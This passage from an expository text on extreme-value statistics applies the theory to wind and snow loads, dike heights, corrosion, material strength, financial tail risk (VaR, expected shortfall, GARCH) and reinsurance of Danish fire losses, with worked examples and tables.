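| 1,000 years | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| 10,000 years | 1.60 | 1.67 | 2.34 |

The European law has no upper limit and the Australian one does, but they differ by less than 2 percent even at a million years. Whether wind has an upper limit therefore matters much less for building design than the choice between fitting speed and fitting pressure. Part of the gap between the American column and the others comes instead from the American formula's assumption that annual maxima vary more from year to year.

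A load factor of 1.5 thus corresponds to a return period of about 4,200 years under the European formula and 475 years under the American one. Since 2010 the US standard has instead mapped the rare wind speed directly. An ordinary building must withstand the 700-year wind, with a load factor of 1. This makes the intended return period explicit, but the mapped speed still depends on the tail of the fitted distribution.

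The assumption most likely to fail in all three standards is that one distribution describes every strong wind. Wind speeds from thunderstorms and from large winter storms have different tails, so estimates from a short record can be wrong, as they can for rainfall that includes hurricanes.

### Heavier tails in snow and electricity

US design snow loads used to be set the same way, by multiplying a 50-year load by a single factor. But places with equal 50-year loads can have very different tails. In the Colorado mountains, snow builds up over months, while on the plains one or two storms produce the year's maximum. Britto and Bean cite a study of more than 300 Colorado stations, which found that equal safety required slightly lower design loads at high elevations and higher ones, sometimes substantially, on the eastern plains.

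With the newer method, engineers design directly for a target failure probability. They simulate the largest ground snow load in 50 years from a GEV distribution, convert it to a roof load, and draw random values for the weight of the roof and the strength of its members. They count the failures and increase the strength until the failure rate meets the target. With the GEV parameters that Britto and Bean list for an earlier national study, the resulting design load is 3.2 times the 50-year load in Denver, where ξ is 0.25, and 1.6 times in Duluth, where ξ is zero, so a single factor of 1.6 would leave Denver's roofs much too weak.

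The design load depends heavily on ξ. Adding 0.05 to Denver's ξ raises the load by 37 percent, whereas raising μ by half adds less than 3 percent. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a median standard error of 0.14 across the stations, nearly three times that change. The calculation also assumes stationarity, which is doubtful for snow in a warming climate.

Electrical engineers size cables and transformers for customers' peak demand. A traditional rule, Velander's formula, estimates the peak from the yearly consumption E as αE + β√E, with constants α and β for each type of customer. In *Extreme Value Distributions of Peak Loads for Non-residential Customer Segments*, Shi, Cator and colleagues (2025) derive a version of this formula from extreme-value theory. They treat the peak as the maximum of the loads at a fixed set of busy times, and assume that each load follows the same distribution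 once a multiple of E is subtracted and the result is divided by a multiple of √E. Their model needs four parameters, down from 82 in their earlier version.

Likelihood-ratio tests favoured the Fréchet law over the Gumbel law for the groups of large customers in the study. This result helps estimate the peak demand of a new customer whose consumption is known. But the data compare different customers, so the result doesn't show that any one customer's demand has a power-law tail. Mixing customers with different habits can thicken the tail, much as varying storm parameters can for rainfall.

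### How high should a dike be?

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm surge broke through dikes in the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. The government's Delta Commission then set a standard for central Holland, the most densely populated part of the coast. Defences there had to withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any given year. At Hook of Holland, that level was about 5 metres above the Dutch reference level, more than a metre above the 1953 peak.

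The mathematician David van Dantzig, who worked for the commission, treated the height as an economic problem. Higher dikes cost more but prevent more damage, so the best height minimises the sum of the building cost and the expected losses. In a simple version, raising the dike by X metres costs kX. A flood causes damage V, and the yearly chance of one is p₀e^(−X/σ), as it is far out in a Gumbel tail. With a discount rate r, the losses from all future years have a present value of p₀e^(−X/σ)V/r. The total is

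kX + p₀e^(−X/σ)V/r

Setting its slope to zero gives the best yearly flood probability:

p = krσ/V

The best flood probability does not depend on the dike's present height. Suppose an extra metre of dike costs 100 million euros, a flood would cause 20 billion euros of damage, r is 3 percent and σ is 0.3 metres. The best flood probability is then 1 in 22,000 a year. If the protected property doubles in value, the best probability halves, which requires raising the dike by only another 0.21 metres.

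Making a dike very safe costs relatively little because the tail is exponential, so each tenfold reduction in risk needs the same extra 0.69 metres of height. With a positive ξ, each further tenfold reduction would need more height than the last. The formula also requires a monetary value for human lives and assumes that a dike fails only when the water rises above it. Dikes can fail earlier, when water seeps underneath or the soil slides. Since 2017, Dutch law has limited the probability of flooding, including flooding from these earlier failures.

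Estimating a 10,000-year sea level from about a century of measurements requires extrapolating far beyond the data. Van den Brink and Können fitted the Gumbel law and the generalized extreme-value (GEV) distribution to annual maxima from 1896 to 2005 at Scheveningen, on the coast near The Hague. The two curves were similar, but the Gumbel law put the 10,000-year level 17 centimetres higher than the GEV did, with a 95 percent confidence interval only a quarter as wide. The two laws gave the 1953 flood return periods of 455 and 602 years.

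The narrow interval is justified only if ξ is zero. To check this, van den Brink and Können used 17 climate-model runs of 150 years each to drive a model of North Sea surges. The best common value of ξ for 19 stations was −0.005. Their test on the highest values, which covered the equivalent of 10,200 independent years, showed no bias in the Gumbel extrapolation. Measurements from 30 Dutch stations agreed, but could confirm the law only up to return periods of about 400 years. Beyond that, the evidence for ξ = 0 comes from the models.

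They also found that a poor choice of tail can make defences more expensive than necessary. An earlier study had fitted exponential tails to wave heights above a threshold. According to the test, that study's 100-year wave height had a return period of about 330 years. Gumbel fits to the annual maxima lowered the 100-year wave heights by 15 percent on average.

Other coasts may have different tails. Gorse, Roustant and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of extreme functionals in meteoceanic data*, studied surges at Gâvres in Brittany, where a storm flooded about 120 houses in 2008. The surges had a short tail and were strongly dependent on one another. Surges 50 tidal cycles apart, roughly 26 days, still had a correlation of about 0.10. The researchers also modeled how a surge develops over the six hours around high tide, because flooding depends on this as well as on the peak.

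For Dutch dikes, stationarity is now the assumption most likely to fail. If the scale parameter σ is 0.3 metres, a half-metre rise in sea level makes the water exceed any given high level about five times as often.

### The deepest pit in a tank

Corrosion can eat small pits into a steel tank, and the deepest one causes the first leak. Inspectors can rarely measure every pit, so they examine a few patches and extrapolate. The patches serve as blocks, with area in place of time. If the deepest pit in a patch of area a follows a Gumbel law with location μ and scale σ, the deepest pit in the whole tank, of area A, follows one with the same scale and the location

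μ + σ log(A/a)

Suppose inspectors measure the deepest pit in each of 20 patches of 0.1 square metres and find μ = 2 mm and σ = 0.3 mm. The tank has an area of 200 square metres, or 2,000 patches. The location for the whole tank is 2 + 0.3 × 7.60, or 4.28 mm. If the wall is 6 mm thick, the chance that a pit has gone through it is 0.3 percent.

That estimate is uncertain because the inspectors have seen only 1 percent of the surface. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the location for the whole tank has a standard error of 0.43 mm. If it is too low by that amount, the chance of a hole is 1.3 percent. The shape parameter ξ matters even more, since with the same μ and σ for the patches, the location for the tank would be 3.6 mm if ξ is −0.1 and 5.4 mm if ξ is 0.1.

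These calculations also assume that the unseen surface corrodes like the inspected patches. This assumption is the most doubtful one, because pits often concentrate at welds, at the waterline or under sludge. If inspectors choose only patches that are easy to reach, they may greatly underestimate the deepest pit. They should inspect the different zones separately and multiply the zones' distribution functions, as for two kinds of storm.

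Irfan and colleagues apply the same idea to the deepest valley in the rough surface of 3D-printed metal. Their optical scan measured about 200 million points over an area of 4 by 5 mm. They fitted Gumbel laws to blocks from a 1 by 5 mm strip and compared the predictions with the deepest valley in the whole area. On five more specimens from the same printing process, the average prediction error ranged from 5.5 to 7.1 percent across the square block sizes they had selected.

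These errors are small, but the extrapolation covers only a fourfold increase in area. The published formula also uses the number of blocks in the strip rather than in the whole area, so it omits the shift of σ log 4. Choosing block sizes partly by how well they predict the known deepest valley can hide this omission, which would matter much more for a large component. The method also relies on constant printing conditions.

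### The weakest link

A brittle material such as glass or ceramic breaks at its worst flaw, as a chain breaks at its weakest link. If a piece consists of n independent elements, it survives a stress x only if all of them do. If each element has probability F(x) of breaking at or below x, the piece survives with probability (1 − F(x))^n.

Strength can't be negative, which restricts the possible limits. Gomes (2020), in *Revisiting Rates of Convergence and Penultimate Approximations for Extremes*, notes that minima of non-negative quantities can approach only the Weibull law or the Gumbel law for minima. If F(x) behaves like (x/s)^k near zero, the limit is the Weibull law, and the piece breaks at or below x with probability

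1 − exp(−n(x/s)^k)

Larger pieces are therefore weaker. Multiplying the volume by m divides the typical strength by m^(1/k). With k = 10, a part that is twice as long, wide and thick as a test piece has eight times the volume and is 19 percent weaker.

In 1948, the American statistician Benjamin Epstein applied extreme-value theory to such size effects in the fracture of solids and, with a colleague, in the electrical breakdown of paper capacitors. A capacitor breaks down at the worst spot in its insulating paper, so one with a larger area tends to fail at a lower voltage. How the voltage falls with area depends on the flaws. Each time the area doubles, the breakdown voltage falls by a fixed amount if the Gumbel law for minima holds, or by a fixed percentage if the Weibull law does.

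The two laws can be hard to distinguish in tests and still give very different predictions for large parts. Here is the stress, in megapascals, by which 63 percent of pieces have broken. The Weibull law has k = 10, and the Gumbel law for minima has a scale of 10 and nearly the same distribution for the test piece:

| Volume, in test pieces | Weibull | Gumbel for minima |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
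| 10 | 79 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | −38 |

The Gumbel law fails for large enough parts because it predicts a negative strength, which is impossible. The Weibull law avoids this problem but can still be wrong, because it assumes that a large part contains the same kinds of flaws as a small one, only more of them. A thick casting that cools slowly may contain flaws that no small test piece had. The weakest-link argument also fails for a rope or a ductile metal, because the surrounding material takes over the load when one element gives way.

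The same reasoning applies to systems of many components. If 20 components each work with probability 0.9 and the system needs all of them, it works with probability 0.9^20, or 12 percent. If they form ten pairs and the system needs only one working component in each pair, the probability is 0.99^10, or 90 percent.

Gomes studies the opposite arrangement, in which many chains of components run in parallel and the system works as long as one chain is intact. The system's lifetime is then a maximum of minima. Its distribution approaches the Gumbel law slowly as the numbers of chains and components grow. If the lifetimes of the chains follow a Weibull law with k = 2, the penultimate shape for 100 chains is −0.11. The Gumbel law then overestimates the chance of a very long life, which makes the system look more durable than it is, whereas overestimating floods or winds errs on the safe side.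 The calculation also assumes that the chains fail independently, but a single fire or power cut could disable several at once.

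## Why does finance use the heavy-tailed laws?

Annual maxima of wind speed and sea level usually have a shape parameter ξ near or below zero, and for daily rainfall it is about 0.11. For daily stock-market returns, the usual estimate is about 0.33. With a tail that heavy, the Gumbel law badly underestimates large losses. *Financial Risk Forecasting* (Danielsson, 2011) therefore considers only the Fréchet case.

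### A tail exponent near 3

A *return* is the change in a price over a fixed period. Analysts usually work with log-returns, log(today's price/yesterday's price), because they add up over successive days. For small changes, a log-return is almost the same as the percentage change.

*The Asymptotic Distribution of Extreme Stock Market Returns* (Longin, 1996) found that extreme returns follow a Fréchet law in an index of the most traded stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 1885 to 1990. Cotter (2004) found the same in fourteen equity markets in America, Asia and Europe, and also found that losses were more extreme than gains.

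Financial researchers usually report the tail exponent α = 1/ξ. According to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025), estimates from different markets and sampling frequencies are consistently around 3, a pattern known as the cubic law. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) adds that the law seems to hold for periods from 15 seconds to a few days, for gains and losses separately, and for large and small companies in many countries.

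Under the cubic law, a daily loss of more than 10 percent is one eighth as frequent as a loss of more than 5 percent. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the larger loss would be about 40 million billion times rarer than the smaller one.

Recent data broadly agree with the law. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 consistent with it. *Systemic Risk and Default Cascades in Global Equity Markets* (2026) estimates α for 30 assets, with about 2,500 losing days for each. The median is 2.9, but the estimates range from 1.5 for the Brazilian retailer Americanas to 4.8 for Tesla. With about a hundred extreme losses per asset, an estimate near 3 has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance alone doesn't explain a range this wide. Tesla can have a fairly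 light tail even though it is volatile, because α measures how far an asset's extreme losses exceed its own ordinary ones.

The estimate also depends on where the analyst starts the tail. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) obtains 2.69 from the 50 largest daily losses of the S&P 500 and 2.85 from the 500 largest, so the choice makes little difference there. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) finds that the choice matters more when the tail contains few observations. It also notes that returns over longer periods look closer to normal, which leaves a smaller range for the power law to describe.

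Nobody has established that the tail is exactly a power law. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* examines 100 years of the Dow and argues that the standard estimators can't reliably distinguish a power law from a stretched exponential. A stretched exponential has a tail like exp(−x^k) with k below 1 and is in the Gumbel domain of attraction. With k = 0.35, the penultimate shape for the maximum of 250 trading days is 0.34, about what the cubic law implies, but it falls to 0.18 for the maximum of a century. As with rainfall, a positive ξ can fit the data well and still overestimate losses far beyond them.

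### How volatility clusters thicken the tail

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns at a given time. It clusters, so large price changes tend to follow other large changes, in either direction. This clustering can give returns a heavy tail even if the shocks are normally distributed.

Suppose volatility is 1 percent on 95 percent of days and 3 percent on the rest. On a calm day, a loss above 5 percent exceeds five standard deviations and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. On a turbulent day, its probability is 4.8 percent. Overall, such a loss occurs about once in 420 trading days. With constant volatility and the same overall variance, it would occur about once in 84,000 trading days, or more than 300 years.

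With only two levels of volatility, the distribution is still in the Gumbel domain, like the mixture of wet and dry regimes in Koutsoyiannis's rainfall simulation. Producing a true power law requires volatility with no upper limit. The standard model of changing volatility, called *GARCH* (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), has this property. In its simplest form, today's variance v_t depends on yesterday's variance and on yesterday's shock Z, a standard normal variable:

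v_t = c + (b + aZ²) v_(t−1)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.89, the multiplier A = b + aZ² averages 0.99, so the variance doesn't explode in the long run. But A exceeds 1 whenever the shock is larger than 1.05 standard deviations, which happens on 29 percent of days, and a run of such days can multiply the variance many times over.

The tail exponent follows from a consistency argument. Suppose the variance exceeds a high level v with probability Kv^(−m), for some constant K. After one more day, the probability is approximately the average of K(v/A)^(−m), which equals Kv^(−m) times the average of A^m. The tail can stay the same from day to day only if

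average of A^m = 1

With our numbers, the average of A² is b² + 2ab + 3a² = 1.0001, so m is almost exactly 2. A return is proportional to the square root of the variance, which doubles the exponent. The returns therefore have α close to 4, or ξ close to 0.25, even though every shock is normal.

Volatility clustering explains only part of the heavy tail in returns. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, divided daily returns by their estimated volatility and found that the scaled returns still had heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* reviews other possible causes. The sizes of large investment funds may follow a power law, which would make their orders and the resulting price changes follow one too. Traders may also imitate one another when prices move.

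### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A bank needs to know how much capital would cover its losses on all but the worst days. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level q is the q quantile of the loss, so the portfolio's daily loss exceeds the 99.9 percent VaR on one day in 1,000. The *expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR.

Both follow from the GPD, the limit law for threshold exceedances. Let p be the fraction of days on which the loss exceeds a threshold u. Above u,

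P(loss > x) = p(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives

VaR = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/(1 − q))^ξ − 1]

To find the expected shortfall, treat VaR as a new, higher threshold. The losses beyond it follow a GPD with the same ξ and the scale σ + ξ(VaR − u), and the mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ. Therefore

ES = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u))/(1 − ξ)

This is finite only if ξ is below 1.

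Suppose a portfolio loses more than 2 percent on 5 percent of days, with σ = 0.7 percent and ξ = 0.3. For the 99.9 percent level, p/(1 − q) is 0.05/0.001, or 50, and 50^0.3 is 3.23. The VaR is 2 + (0.7/0.3) × 2.23, or 7.2 percent. The scale above that level is 0.7 + 0.3 × 5.2, or 2.26 percent. Losses beyond VaR therefore exceed it by an average of 2.26/(1 − 0.3), or 3.2 percentage points, and the expected shortfall is 10.4 percent.

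With ξ = 0, the exponential tail that matches the Gumbel law, VaR is u + σ log(p/(1 − q)) and the expected shortfall is σ higher. The two tails compare as follows:

| Level | VaR, ξ = 0 | VaR, ξ = 0.3 | ES, ξ = 0 | ES, ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 99.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 99.99% | 6.4% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

With an exponential tail, the portfolio's 99.9 percent VaR is 4.7 percent, so a bank using that model would expect a larger loss about once every four years. If the true ξ is 0.3, such a loss occurs about once in 270 trading days, or almost every year.

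The comparison is slightly unfair, because an analyst who fitted an exponential tail to these losses would choose a larger scale. The average exceedance under ξ = 0.3 is 1.0 percent, so the fitted exponential tail would have σ = 1.0, which gives a 99.9 percent VaR of 5.9 percent and an expected shortfall of 6.9 percent. The larger scale removes about half of the error in VaR but less than a third of the error in expected shortfall.

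VaR can also make diversification look riskier, even when the tail is estimated correctly. Suppose two bonds each lose 100 euros with probability 0.7 percent, independently. Each has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1 percent. The chance that at least one defaults is 1.4 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 100 euros. A bank could therefore hide risk by dividing a portfolio between its trading desks. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, is 70 euros for each bond and about 100 euros for the pair. The pair's shortfall is less than the 140 euro sum for the separate bonds, which correctly reflects the lower risk of spreading the money.

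*Derivatives of Risk Measures* (Gankhuu, 2024) explains that expected shortfall always has this property, called subadditivity, while VaR does not always have it. In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted expected shortfall at the 97.5 percent level for market risk. However, expected shortfall depends on the whole tail beyond VaR, including losses larger than any in the record, so an error in ξ affects it more than it affects VaR.

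### Forecasting volatility first

A GPD fitted directly to daily losses describes an average over calm and turbulent times. A risk manager estimating tomorrow's possible losses also needs to account for current volatility. McNeil and Frey's method does this in two steps.

The analyst first fits a GARCH model to the last 1,000 daily losses. The model gives a forecast of tomorrow's mean μ and volatility s. She then subtracts the estimated mean from each past loss and divides by that day's estimated volatility. The results, called standardised residuals, are close to independent, so the assumptions of extreme-value theory suit them much better than the raw losses. She fits a GPD to the 100 largest and calculates their quantile z_q. Tomorrow's risk measures, as Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) write them, are

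VaR = μ + s z_q

ES = μ + s × (average residual above z_q)

McNeil and Frey illustrate the method with 1,000 days of the S&P index that include the crash of October 1987. They fit a GPD to the residuals above a threshold of 1.215 and get a scale of 0.568 and ξ = 0.224. The 99 percent quantile of the residuals is then 2.93, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. If μ is zero, the 99 percent VaR is 2.3 percent when the forecast volatility is 0.8 percent, and 11.7 percent when it is 4 percent. Changes in volatility therefore affect tomorrow's VaR far more than the choice of tail. The standard error of ξ is 0.122, so 1,000 days are barely enough to show that the residuals have a power-law tail.

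To test the method, they repeated the whole procedure every day on five historical series and counted the days when the loss exceeded the previous day's VaR. At the 99.5 percent level, the counts were:

| Method | S&P | DAX | BMW shares | Dollar–pound rate | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 37 | 26 | 26 | 16 | 17 |
| GARCH with GPD tail | 43 | 24 | 29 | 21 | 18 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | 63 | 44 | 57 | 41 | 33 |
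| GARCH with Student's t shocks | 45 | 32 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| GPD without volatility model | 50 | 36 | 31 | 21 | 11 |

Each method was tested at three levels on the five series, giving 15 cases. A statistical test rejected the normal model in 11 cases, the GPD without a volatility model in three, and the two-step method in none.

This is strong evidence against normal shocks but weaker evidence for extreme-value theory in particular, because the test never rejected the model with Student's t shocks either, and that model also has a power-law tail. McNeil and Frey prefer the GPD because they can fit it to gains and losses separately. In the S&P example, ξ was 0.224 for losses but −0.096 for gains, and a symmetric t-distribution can't reproduce that difference.

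The counts also make the GPD without a volatility model look better than it is. Its total number of failures is often about right, but they come several in a row when markets are turbulent, and a bank can absorb one unexpected loss more easily than five in a fortnight.

For expected shortfall, the normal model failed every test. The two-step method did much better, but it still failed in four of 15 cases by underestimating the shortfall, three of them for the S&P and DAX indices. VaR tests that only count how often losses exceed the VaR estimate don't detect this kind of error.

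Regulators at the time required banks to cover ten-day losses, which many estimated by multiplying the one-day VaR by √10. This rule does not account for how turbulent days tend to follow one another. For the S&P, losses exceeded the scaled 99 percent VaR 206 times, when the expected count was 74. McNeil and Frey instead simulated ten-day paths from the fitted model, which reduced the count to 85. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) keeps the two steps but replaces the tail estimator with one designed to have less bias, and reports more accurate VaR estimates in backtests.

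Some institutions want a risk estimate that follows volatility less closely. *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns* argues that a pension fund with a long horizon should model the average distribution, because volatility clusters largely disappear from monthly returns but the heavy tail does not. Banks may also prefer the average distribution to avoid constantly changing their traders' limits. McNeil and Frey reply that risk does change with volatility, and that a bank which can't raise capital overnight can still reduce its positions. A bank might reasonably use both methods, the two-step method for tomorrow's risk and the average distribution for a loss expected once in five years.

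### Danish fires

Insurers often buy protection from reinsurers against very large claims, and reinsurers sell it in layers. A reinsurer that covers the layer from 50 to 200 million kroner pays nothing on a 40 million loss, 30 million on an 80 million loss, and 150 million on any loss above 200 million. To set a premium, it must estimate the expected payout, which depends on a part of the tail with very little data.

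McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner from 1980 to 1990, adjusted for inflation. Only six were between 50 and 200 million, and the largest was 263 million. A lognormal distribution fitted to all the losses had too thin a tail for the largest ones, and a simple Pareto distribution had too thick a tail. A GPD fitted to the exceedances of a high threshold matched them better, but the results varied with the threshold and with single fires. These are some of his results, in millions of kroner:

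| GPD fit | ξ | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss | Expected payout per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 4 | 0.72 | 147 | 770 | 0.24 |
| Threshold 10 | 0.50 | 95 | 306 | 0.13 |
| Threshold 20 | 0.68 | 103 | 477 | 0.15 |
| Threshold 10, largest loss removed | 0.39 | 77 | 201 | 0.09 |
| Threshold 10, loss of 350 added | 0.60 | 118 | 469 | 0.19 |

With about 196 such fires a year, the expected payout for the whole country would be 25 million kroner a year with a threshold of 10 and 47 million with a threshold of 4. McNeil suggests that a cautious reinsurer might choose the lower threshold even though the GPD fits slightly worse there. He also notes that competition may push a company towards the higher threshold, because it justifies a cheaper policy.

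The advantage of the GPD over ordinary curve-fitting is therefore limited. Resnick (1997), in *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, found that other statistical techniques support McNeil's conclusions, so there is little doubt that the tail is heavy. The premium is much less certain, because one fire in eleven years of data can change it by almost a third.

### When the mean is infinite

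The expected payout of a layer is the area under the tail, P(loss > x), between its lower and upper limits. When ξ is 1 or more, this area grows without bound as the upper limit rises, so no finite premium can cover the expected cost of unlimited insurance.

Suppose every loss is at least 1 million, with the exact Pareto tail x^(−1/ξ), and a reinsurer covers the part above 50 million. The expected payout per loss, in millions, depends on the cap:

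| ξ | Cap at 200 million | Cap at 2 billion | Cap at 20 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.0 | Infinite |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 25.3 | Infinite |

With ξ = 0.5, raising the cap above 2 billion adds almost nothing to the premium. With ξ = 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds the same 2.3 million. With ξ = 1.25, each tenfold increase adds more than the last, so the premium depends mainly on the cap.

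Diversification fails too. If n independent losses each exceed a high level x with probability x^(−α), their sum exceeds x with probability close to nx^(−α), because one huge loss usually causes the excess. The average loss therefore exceeds x with probability

n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α)

With α = 3, pooling ten losses makes an extreme average 100 times rarer than an extreme single loss. With α = 1, pooling makes no difference. With α = 0.8, pooling makes extreme averages 1.6 times as frequent, so ten insurers who share their risks equally are each more likely to have a ruinous year.

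Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review data that seem to have tails this heavy. The best-known case is *operational risk*, a bank's losses from causes such as fraud, human error and system failures. In 2004, Moscadelli estimated α for eight business lines, using data collected by the Basel Committee. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1. Other studies put α at 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

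These estimates are uncertain. Only two of Moscadelli's six were significantly below 1, and the data pooled many banks of different sizes, which can thicken the tail. The true mean must also be finite, because a loss can't exceed the total amount of money in the world.

Chen and Wang accept that money is finite but defend the models for fitting the available data better. An analyst can impose a cap to make the mean finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on the cap, as it does in the table. Chen and Wang recommend relying on quantiles and other rank-based methods whenever an infinite mean is possible. This advice is sound for measuring risk, but an insurer still has to charge a premium, and the safest response is to limit the cover.

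### Objections from within finance

Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, called the recent optimism about the method "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated". They described several pitfalls and ways to avoid some of them. McNeil and Frey credit them with independently proposing to apply extreme-value theory to the residuals of a volatility model. This approach largely answers the objection that returns are not independent, at least for next-day forecasts.

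A long record of daily returns contains few independent extremes, because extreme days cluster in crises. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) finds an extremal index different from 1 in every combination of similarly moving stocks it examines, which means that extremes cluster throughout the market. A century of daily returns covers about 25,000 days. If the worst 1 percent, or 250 days, came from 25 separate crises, treating those days as independent would give Hill's estimate of ξ = 0.33 a standard error of 0.02. Counting each crisis as one observation would raise the standard error to 0.07, and the 95 percent interval for α = 1/ξ would then run from about 2.2 to 4.9.

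GlobalCapital's *Extreme Value VaR* points out that risk models tend to fail in large market moves, when banks need them most, and that hydrologists and structural engineers use extreme-value theory for the same type of problem. Even an imprecise power-law tail is a better guide to such moves than a normal distribution. But a bank that reports a 99.99 percent VaR to two decimal places conveys more confidence than data from 25 crises can support.

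A longer record helps only if the tail stays the same over time. *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions* (2025) looks for changes in the tail across 24,114 daily S&P 500 returns from 1929 to 2024. The evidence is mixed, and the method can't formally distinguish a changing exponent from changing volatility. One earlier study found that the exponent varied, while another couldn't reject a constant exponent for 1988 to 2012.

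Risk models can also affect the market they measure, whereas a hydrologist's estimate doesn't change a river's floods. Suppose many banks are at a fixed VaR limit when volatility doubles. Each bank's VaR doubles too, so each must sell half of its risky assets to return to its limit. If they all sell at once, prices fall and volatility rises again, which forces more sales. Economists call this *endogenous risk*. The tail estimated from past data then describes a market in which fewer banks followed the same rule.

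Feedback of this kind can't be the main reason for heavy tails, because Longin found them in data that end in 1990, before VaR limits became common. Past returns also reflect earlier kinds of forced selling, so the fitted tail already includes some feedback, but it can't include the effects of a new trading rule that has never been through a crisis. The two-step method may make the problem worse if many banks adopt it, because its VaR rises fastest when markets are turbulent. Limits based on the average distribution change more slowly and force fewer sales.

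Stress tests can partly fill this gap. McNeil suggests adding hypothetical losses to the historical data to see how the results change, as he did with the 350 million kroner fire. A bank can also calculate what it would lose if its competitors had to sell the same assets on the same day. But GlobalCapital points out that a scenario doesn't come with a probability.
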